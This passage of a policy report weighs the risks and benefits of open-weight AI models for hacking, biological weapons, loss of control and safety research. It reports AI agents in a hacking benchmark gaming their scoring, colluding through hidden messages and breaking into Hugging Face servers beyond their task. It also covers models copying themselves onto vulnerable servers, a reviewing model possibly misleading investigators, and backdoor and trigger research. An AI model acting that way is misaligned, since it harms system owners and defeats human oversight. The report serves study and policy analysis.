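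Such totals can shrink a lot when people check them. noze cites the paper behind CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, in which 759 crashes led to 9 confirmed new flaws after manual checks. Z.ai's figure is supposed to include only verified flaws, so it shouldn't shrink that much. But it counts flaws whether or not they have been fixed, and users are safer only once they have installed a fix. Attackers could use the same model to find any flaw that was still unfixed when Z.ai published the weights.

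Checking thousands of reported flaws and fixing the real ones is hard work for the volunteers who maintain much of this software. A model can find flaws and draft fixes, but a maintainer still has to check that each fix doesn't break something else. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can ignore the false alarms.

Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help contain OpenAI's agents during an actual attack in July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. An open model has some clear advantages in that situation. People responding to a break-in have to study malicious code and trace what an intruder did, which a filter as strict as Claude Fable 5's may mistake for planning an attack. A company that runs the model itself also doesn't have to send passwords and private records from its logs to an outside firm.

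This is a real benefit, though one case isn't enough to tell how large it is. A closed model might have done as well if the company had already had special access to a version with looser filters. GLM-5.2 is useful to defenders partly because it rarely refuses requests, which also makes it useful to attackers. Giving such a model access to an organisation's systems also carries some risk. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit rule during testing, and advises companies to check how well it obeys restrictions before giving it more access.

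### What would show which side gains more

Saxe told ChinaTalk that AI had so far favoured defenders, partly because they were fixing flaws in such large numbers, but that governments would turn models like GLM and Kimi into powerful weapons through further training. Both could be true, since a government can keep its best attacks secret for years. Counting flaws or benchmark points won't settle which effect is larger. These measurements would be more informative:

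| What to measure | Attackers are gaining if | Defenders are gaining if |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a published fix to the first attack, compared with the time users take to update | Attacks arrive before most updates | Most users update first |
| Who finds serious new flaws first | More flaws come to light through real attacks | More come to light through defenders' own searches |
| Successful break-ins at hospitals, schools and small firms | They rise after strong open models appear | They stay level or fall |
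| Models that investigators recover from attackers' machines | Open-weight models turn up often | Attackers still depend mostly on closed models or none |

Only the last of these bears directly on open release, because a rise in break-ins could instead come from closed models, a war, or a higher price for stolen data. Dream found the attackers' files, which shows that investigators can sometimes recover this kind of evidence. Police and security companies could routinely publish which model they found, as they already do with malware.

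Researchers could also compare attacks on software that people update slowly with attacks on software that updates itself within hours. GLM-5.3's clearest demonstrated use is turning published fixes into attacks. If criminals have adopted it for that, attacks on the slowly updated software should have risen relative to the other kind since the end of August. Closed models with similar abilities had existed since April, but mostly behind access limits or filters. A relative rise that began in September would therefore suggest that the open release contributed, though it would not prove it.

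## Does open release help someone make a biological weapon?

Open-weight models can explain much of the biology relevant to a biological weapon, but there is little evidence so far that they would enable a beginner to make one. Unlike hacking, which can be done entirely on a computer, making a biological weapon also requires successful laboratory work. The largest laboratory trial found that the AI models of mid-2025 gave beginners modest help at most. The best open-weight models are now more capable than the closed models in that trial, so its result may no longer hold.

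### The steps an attacker has to complete

An attack requires several steps, and failure at any of them is enough to stop it.

| Step | What it takes | How a language model might help |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone who wants to kill many people | It could encourage a person already considering violence |
| Knowledge | Understanding which published research matters and how it fits together | It can explain the research and answer follow-up questions |
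| Hands-on skill | Careful manual work, and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong | It can suggest why an experiment failed, but can't do the work |
| Materials | Equipment, supplies and often custom-made DNA | It can help with planning, but suppliers can refuse an order |
| Production | Making enough of the agent and keeping it effective | It can help with troubleshooting |
| Release | Exposing people to the agent before the police intervene | It can help with planning |

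Suppose, for illustration, that a determined attacker has a 30% chance of success at each of the five steps after intent. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 410. A model that made the knowledge step certain would raise the chance to only about 1 in 123, because four difficult steps would remain. A model that doubled the chance of success at three of the steps would raise it to about 1 in 51. Real steps aren't independent, and a patient attacker can try again, but the example shows why knowledge alone may not matter much, while help with several steps could.

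Early arguments about open weights focused on the knowledge a model could provide. In 2023 Gopal and colleagues gave hackathon participants two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the original and one retrained not to refuse, and asked them to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus. The original usually refused, while the retrained version gave some participants most of the key information. The study had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the model had added. Later studies are better designed and use far stronger models.

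### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had a skilled technical team and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

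OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of its open model, to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it further on biology problems while letting it search the web, and separately on hacking challenges. The company never published these versions.

The researchers compared the biology version with a copy of OpenAI's closed model o3 trained not to refuse, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

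| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of an attack | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Higher |

The model beat the human experts' score of roughly 20% on the long answers but did not reach their 54% on finding errors in procedures. The team also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. On these, the model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

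OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" capability. In biology, that label means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI went ahead with it. The version that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) published at the machine-learning conference ICLR describes the "net new harm" as limited.

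The decision looks reasonable for August 2025, but the comparison with o3 was less reassuring because OpenAI had introduced a stronger system, ChatGPT Agent, the month before and was already treating it as High in biology. The comparison with open models probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because the researchers didn't give them the same extra training. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so they could not show whether a person would succeed in a laboratory. A real attacker might have better training data or tools than the researchers used.

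Wallace and colleagues also warned that small additions from successive releases can accumulate. Newer open models such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2 have since overtaken the ones in their comparison, so a much stronger model would now pass the same test. GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 74.5% on olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

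### What testers know about newer open models

Independent testers have published much less about newer open models' abilities in biology than about their hacking abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would do badly on such a test of safeguards but be little use to an attacker. UK AISI and CAISI focused on hacking in their assessment of Kimi K3. The developer Reflection included biological and chemical weapons in its safety evaluations of Beam 1.0, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

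Even if a model's answers were accurate, there would still be a large gap between a test score and a real attack. Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, examines that gap in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. Developers of closed models face the same uncertainty. James Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state programme with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction.

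A company with such doubts about a closed model can still monitor how people use it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biology research and said it had blocked them (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The scientists may not have been trying to make a weapon, but Anthropic could see what they were doing.

### Trials of planning and computer work

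Researchers can measure how much AI helps people by giving it to one group of volunteers and only ordinary internet access to another. The first such trials asked participants to plan an attack on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 improved accuracy at most slightly, a difference that could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND compared 15 teams in a trial of models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were.

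A larger study by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights also found no confirmed benefit in biology (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The study recruited people with a little relevant education, which for biology meant at least one college course but no completed degree in the subject. Experts graded the participants' plans without knowing who had used the model. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only the radiological plans showed a confirmed improvement.

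AI helped much more with biology problems that people can solve on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

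The models often did even better alone than the novices did with them. The novices seem to have used them badly, perhaps by rejecting good answers or asking poor questions. As people get used to working with AI, they may get more help from the same models.

### The laboratory trial

Tests of planning and computer work don't show whether a beginner can carry out an experiment. Earlier public laboratory trials were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

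The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
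| Core tasks, as forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists and forecasters with strong records (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents overestimated how much AI would help, which is understandable given the models' test scores. METR (2026) notes that o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

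AI may still have helped participants in the trial. Those with AI grew cells about six days sooner, and their group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but a moderate benefit is still plausible.

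The trial's models were closed, but they ran without safety filters, much as an open-weight model would on a private server. The participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy supplies or combine the tasks into one project, so even those who finished the tasks had not shown that they could do the whole project unaided.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Many people took the result as evidence that practical skill was the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits that explanation, since video can show movements that are hard to describe in text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) gives a different explanation. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that the AI had often given bad advice.

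They looked closely at the DNA task, which begins with choosing pieces and a method for joining them, a step that requires no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded.

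That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial could find a larger benefit. An open-weight model about as capable as GPT-5.2 might well avoid the same mistakes, but only a test could confirm this.

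### Models that design biological sequences

Chat models such as Kimi K3 learn mostly from text, code and images. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and can propose new ones. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes a January 2026 study of the risks from both kinds of model by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the study, chat models could soon help novices plan and carry out an attack, while future design models could help produce more harmful pathogens or entirely new ones.

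A design model's output is only a proposal, which somebody has to build and test. In a chemical example from MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a drug-discovery model run in reverse generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Making any of them would have been a separate task. Design models are therefore most useful to people who already have the skills and equipment that beginners lack. A chat model that can run other software might make design models easier to use, but somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

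Evo 2, one of the best-known design models, is openly available. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data to make the model less able to design them. This is a narrower form of the data filtering that some developers of chat models use. Many of the missing sequences are in public databases, so a skilled group could try to restore the knowledge with further training. The omission hinders beginners more than it hinders experts, who are also the people most able to use such a model.

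### How worried to be about rare attacks

Sceptics can point out that biological attacks have rarely succeeded. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed, and it killed people with a nerve agent instead. The FBI concluded that an experienced government scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. These cases suggest that a lack of information was not the main obstacle for most would-be attackers. MIT Technology Review reports that a good number of scientists think existing safeguards are sufficient.

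Terrorists also tend to choose cheap, simple and reliable tools. Adam Hadley, director of the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, largely accepts this argument in West Point's journal CTC Sentinel (2026). But Hadley thinks it makes open models more worrying, because a private copy with its refusals removed is cheap, easy to use and invisible to its developer. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which attackers got practical help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those figures cover terrorism in general, so they are evidence that attackers use AI, but not that it helps them with biology.

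Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, dispute the claim that inexperience protects the public. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the beginners learned to grow cells even without AI, but almost nobody completed all three core tasks, which counts against their argument. The trial lasted only eight weeks, though, and a determined person could practise for years.

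The strongest reason for concern is the possible size of an attack. If the chance of an attack that kills a million people were 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 would add 40 expected deaths a year, even though nearly every year would pass without such an attack. Nobody knows the real figures. Someone could use the same arithmetic to justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough disaster, which makes good evidence about the chance of success more important.

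That evidence should include people other than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. A government weapons programme already has experts, so an open model would probably add less to its knowledge. The greatest added danger may come from a small group with some laboratory training that would otherwise need one or two more specialists.

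### What DNA screening can still do

Attackers may need custom-made DNA, and the companies that sell it can check the order and the customer. Software compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones, and staff can ask what a suspicious order is for. These checks work whatever model the customer used, open or closed. In the example at the start of this section, perfect knowledge made an attack 3.3 times as likely. Screening that cut the chance of obtaining materials from 30% to 3% would make an attack a tenth as likely, which would more than cancel that increase.

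Screening DNA orders works only if attackers can't buy from a company that doesn't screen, and Gounder describes gaps in the American system. AI may also make dangerous orders harder to recognise. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that AI agents outperformed the median expert on three biology tasks, including one on evading DNA screening. Checking who the customer is and why they want the DNA would still help when the software misses a dangerous order.

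Screening offers little protection against a government that can make its own DNA. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis which argues more generally that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. The analysis proposes nine layers of defence to cover both. Publishing a capable model's weights weakens control over information, so stopping a lone attacker depends more on controlling materials. DNA companies can keep improving their screening after a release.

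## Does open release make it more likely that people lose control of AI?

Publishing weights makes it harder to stop an AI system that acts against people's wishes, because no single company can switch off every copy. But in the best-documented case so far, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents ran on OpenAI's closed models. Some open-weight models can already copy themselves between poorly protected machines when someone tells them to, but nobody has shown that a model can keep its copies running for long while people are trying to stop it.

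### What losing control means

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is extremely costly or impossible. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank still controls the model, so that is misuse. If the criminal releases an agent that copies itself and then can't stop it, the misuse has become loss of control.

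The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines loss of control more broadly. The definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, it applies to every developer that publishes weights, because the developer can't reliably do these things to other people's copies, although each user can still shut down their own. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish degrees of loss of control, from a minor deviation that someone soon corrects to severe harm that nobody can interrupt.

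People can lose control of AI passively, by handing it more and more decisions until they can no longer check them, or actively, when a system works around human oversight. Public weights matter more for the active kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of the abilities and tendencies this would take, such as deception and self-preservation. It rated active loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and the review covers only models available up to mid-2025.

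### How public weights could contribute

According to *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, closed developers often prevent loss of control by training models to behave well, but someone with an open model's weights could remove that training. A model that no longer refuses requests can be misused, but it still does what its user asks. People would lose control of it only if someone gave it harmful aims of its own, deliberately or by accident. In August 2026, Lambert predicted in *Lessons from the hacks* that attackers would be able to train deliberately misaligned models in three to six months or more. Lambert expects this to be harder than most commentators think, because nearly all public models and training data encourage good behaviour, and new models tend to behave like the ones they learn from.

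An agent could also end up with no operator able to shut it off. If an agent running on a closed model misbehaves, the model's developer can cut off its access, and the owner of the machine it runs on can shut it down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that anyone can build downloaded weights into an autonomous agent without the developer's knowledge. Only the machine's owner could then stop the agent, and the owner may not know it is running.

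A third possibility is that people lose control of AI through carelessness. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many stages of modification by different people in different countries, which makes it hard to track who is running which model. Many of those people will never monitor their agents, though much research on keeping AI under control assumes that the developer does. In the LessWrong forum discussion *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, one participant argues that safety researchers pay far too little attention to operators who skip basic precautions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar gap, because it treats open weights mainly as a misuse problem and loss of control mainly as a problem of oversight inside AI companies.

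Finally, open models can't be recalled if governments later agree to slow down AI. If they agreed to stop using models above some level of ability, closed developers could switch theirs off, but copies of open models would keep running. Open release would be less of a problem for an agreement to stop training stronger models, since few organisations have the hardware to train them.

Tse and colleagues include loss of control among their red lines. They recommend doing more of the safety work during pre-training and giving more responsibility to everyone else who handles the model, because a developer can do so little after release.

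### Could an AI keep copies of itself running?

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI agent's ability to spread on its own by acquiring resources, copying itself and coping with new problems. Open weights supply only part of what an agent would need to do this.

| Requirement | Do open weights help? |
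|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Yes. An agent can download them, while a closed model would have to steal its own from the developer |
| GPUs with enough memory | Only if the model is small. Qwen3.6-27B needs one data-centre GPU, Kimi K3 at least eight |
| Money, or access to other people's machines | No. The agent has to earn it, steal it or get it from someone |
| Concealment | Partly. The developer can't see the agent, but the machine's owner and the hosting company may |

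In 2025, AISI tested these abilities separately with *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that cover obtaining weights, acquiring resources, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it running. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat, but they succeeded at many of the individual tasks. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at the other tasks.

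*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps together. Researchers from the nonprofit Palisade Research told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from 6% for Opus 4 nine months earlier. It could not access its own weights, so it installed an open Qwen model instead. Open weights could therefore also help a closed model that had escaped its developer's supervision, by giving it another, weaker model to leave running.

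In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the initial instruction. Each target had a GPU, one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the agent was told where to find it. The researchers think finding suitable machines on the real internet is probably the main obstacle to spreading.

The number of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one working successor before someone shuts it down. In tests where copies of a larger Qwen model launched the next attack themselves, 2 of 32 runs worked. At that rate, a copy would have to find and attack about 16 suitable machines to replace itself.

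An agent could pay for hardware, but only enough to run a weak model. The researchers estimated that the single GPU Qwen3.6-27B used would rent for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Eight B300s, the minimum for Kimi K3, would cost about $245,000 to $760,000 a year at late-November rents. An agent that earned or stole that much would leave a trail of payments, and one that took over someone's GPUs would slow down the owner's work. Large file transfers are another sign of such an agent, although they are common in companies that work with AI.

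The agent would also have to try to copy itself. Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that AISI never saw a model try to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have provoked attempts by telling models that someone was about to replace them. For now, an agent seems more likely to spread because a person deliberately launched it to copy itself, and that person could easily lose track of it.

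Anthropic and OpenAI once listed replication in their safety rules as an ability that required safeguards, but neither now makes a model's release depend on it. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed had conflicting results. They didn't include the Palisade experiment, which is stronger evidence that models can copy themselves but provides little evidence on whether the copies would survive.

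### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters for the test and wasn't running the monitors that read a model's reasoning. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

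METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did next. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

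Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything, but they believed OpenAI's scoring program would check how they had obtained them. To learn how the program worked, some looked for records of earlier tests on Hugging Face. On July 10 one found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part. Many noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task, but few held back. The attack gained them nothing, because the scoring program did not check how the flags were obtained.

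A large share of the agents stopped early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The company announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until July 19, and OpenAI connected the two attacks on July 20. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

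People regained control within days, so the break-in falls well short of the strictest definitions of loss of control. But it weakens a judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, that AI systems at the time could not combine the relevant abilities for sustained periods in real environments.

### What the break-in shows about openness

OpenAI kept its model's weights private, but that did not keep the model under control. Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk that Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and AISI had all had similar incidents within about a year, and that basic, well-known security measures would have prevented them.

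These incidents don't show that open models are safer. Closed developers have the most capable models and run them in enormous numbers, so new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to appear there first. Closed developers also keep records, whereas if an agent built on GLM-5.3 did something similar on a private server, the public might never hear of it.

OpenAI's response depended on having the only copy of the research model. The company deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted access even for its own researchers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that, in later tests, ChatGPT's usual software and instructions made models less likely to break into infrastructure, at best by a factor of 100 or more. People who run downloaded weights can leave out such protections.

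Few of them could have run OpenAI's whole experiment, but they could afford to run as many agents as attacked Hugging Face. By the rough estimate given earlier, renting enough GPUs for about 2,000 Kimi K3 agents would cost a few hundred dollars an hour. OpenAI's agents were more capable than K3 and some reasoned for days, so the comparison shows only that the need for hardware wouldn't by itself prevent a repeat. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

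### Would stronger closed systems protect against open ones?

One reassuring argument, made by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is that the leading companies will always have a better model than the most dangerous open one. If the best closed systems are aligned with people's interests, they will have about six months to warn of a danger and help prepare for it, and will still have the advantage afterwards. Alexander also points out that people who download a model can use it but can't become a leading laboratory. A runaway copy would have the same difficulty, because it would be competing against better models with far more hardware while running on whatever GPUs it could rent or steal.

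This works only if the lead lasts. Open models have recently been about half a year behind closed ones at release, but that gap can shrink when closed developers are cautious. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was about to deploy, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. If closed developers stop whenever they discover a danger and open developers continue, people will have less warning just when they need it.

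Defenders also have to use the time. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

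AI could also copy itself faster than companies notice it. In the Palisade experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 figure that Air and colleagues cite. AI monitoring could close much of that gap if people turn it on. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

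The hardest condition to meet is that the leading models are trustworthy. METR had far too many records to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the researchers on purpose. Using closed models to guard against open ones would mean trusting them with much more than analysing records.

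Lambert is more hopeful, and thinks people can solve the problem of using AI to supervise AI. The agents helped one another much as good colleagues would, and Lambert takes this as a sign that training does shape how models behave. Alexander writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, and makes the argument only for a future in which the companies have learned how. If they don't learn, the most capable systems will be the greater danger, and withholding the weights of models six months behind them would do little to reduce it.

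## What does safety gain from open weights?

Open weights help safety most by letting researchers study and change a model's internals without its developer's permission. They also let outsiders check a developer's claims and let users keep using a model after its provider withdraws it. They do less to stop a few companies or governments from dominating AI, because running models at scale takes many GPUs. Nobody can yet interpret published weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

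### Research inside a model

Researchers get little from closed models besides text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) found no closed model that gives access to its internal states, the numbers passed from layer to layer as the model runs.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows one thing researchers can do with those numbers. A team at Inria, a French research institute, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that had a harmless hidden behaviour. A fixed sequence of tokens, the trigger, made them switch from English to French or German. The team used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. Some features indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features could stop the change of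 language, and activating some could cause it without the trigger.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models that developers trained with harmless triggers and published for safety research. The results suggest that triggers learned in pre-training work through a model's ordinary language circuits, so monitors that look for unusual internal activity might miss them.

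Other safety research needs much less access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, that it was trained not to admit. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the models. This rose to 58% with the best extra tool, which only gave the models varied pieces of text to continue. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, repeated part of their work on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

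| Research | Was an API enough? | Would approved access be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing triggers (*LLM Forensics*) | No | Yes, if the company let researchers record and change internal activity |
| Finding hidden behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Yes for the best tools, if the API accepts unformatted text | Yes, but others could not download the altered models and repeat the work |
| Planting behaviours by fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | Yes, for part of it | Yes |
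| Investigating the Hugging Face attack (METR) | No | Yes, METR worked inside OpenAI |

Approved access can provide things that weights don't, such as the records METR used. But the company decides who gets access, what they may study and when their access ends.

Most of these experiments used small or fairly old models, so similar work could continue even if developers released no stronger open models. The research value of a release, like its risk, depends on what is already available. DeepSeek R1 added a lot because, as Casper and colleagues note, it allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Researchers could not have studied the internals of a strong reasoning model using only older chat models. A release that only slightly improves on existing open models probably adds much less.

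### What outsiders can check

Chinese developers publish few safety results. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by the day of launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, but the public has to rely on outsiders for safety evidence about most of the models.

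Open weights can help evaluators check a developer's claims privately. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although Z.ai, the model's developer, had placed its coding ability roughly between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI could have made this comparison through an API, but it ran the weights on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the questions. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

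Testers of a hosted model can't always be sure which model is answering. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a safeguard passed suspected distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 without telling the user, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Researchers objected, and Anthropic made the switch visible two days later. Until then, a tester whose questions triggered the safeguard could have recorded Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

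Outsiders can also fine-tune an open model as an attacker would and measure what it can do once it no longer refuses requests. They can't repeat the model's training from the weights alone, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

### Keeping a model that its provider withdraws

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it and Mythos from all users. Amazon had told White House officials about a jailbreak, and the White House responded with export controls covering all foreign nationals. The Stimson Center reports that Anthropic withdrew both models because complying was so complicated. Fable 5 later became available again, but businesses that relied on it had no control over when that happened.

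Someone with a downloaded model avoids this and keeps any fine-tuned versions and all records on their own machines. They can also move the model to another hosting company if the first raises its prices or closes their account. This matters for safety when people need a model urgently. Hugging Face used open models to analyse the logs of the July attack because commercial closed models had refused, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

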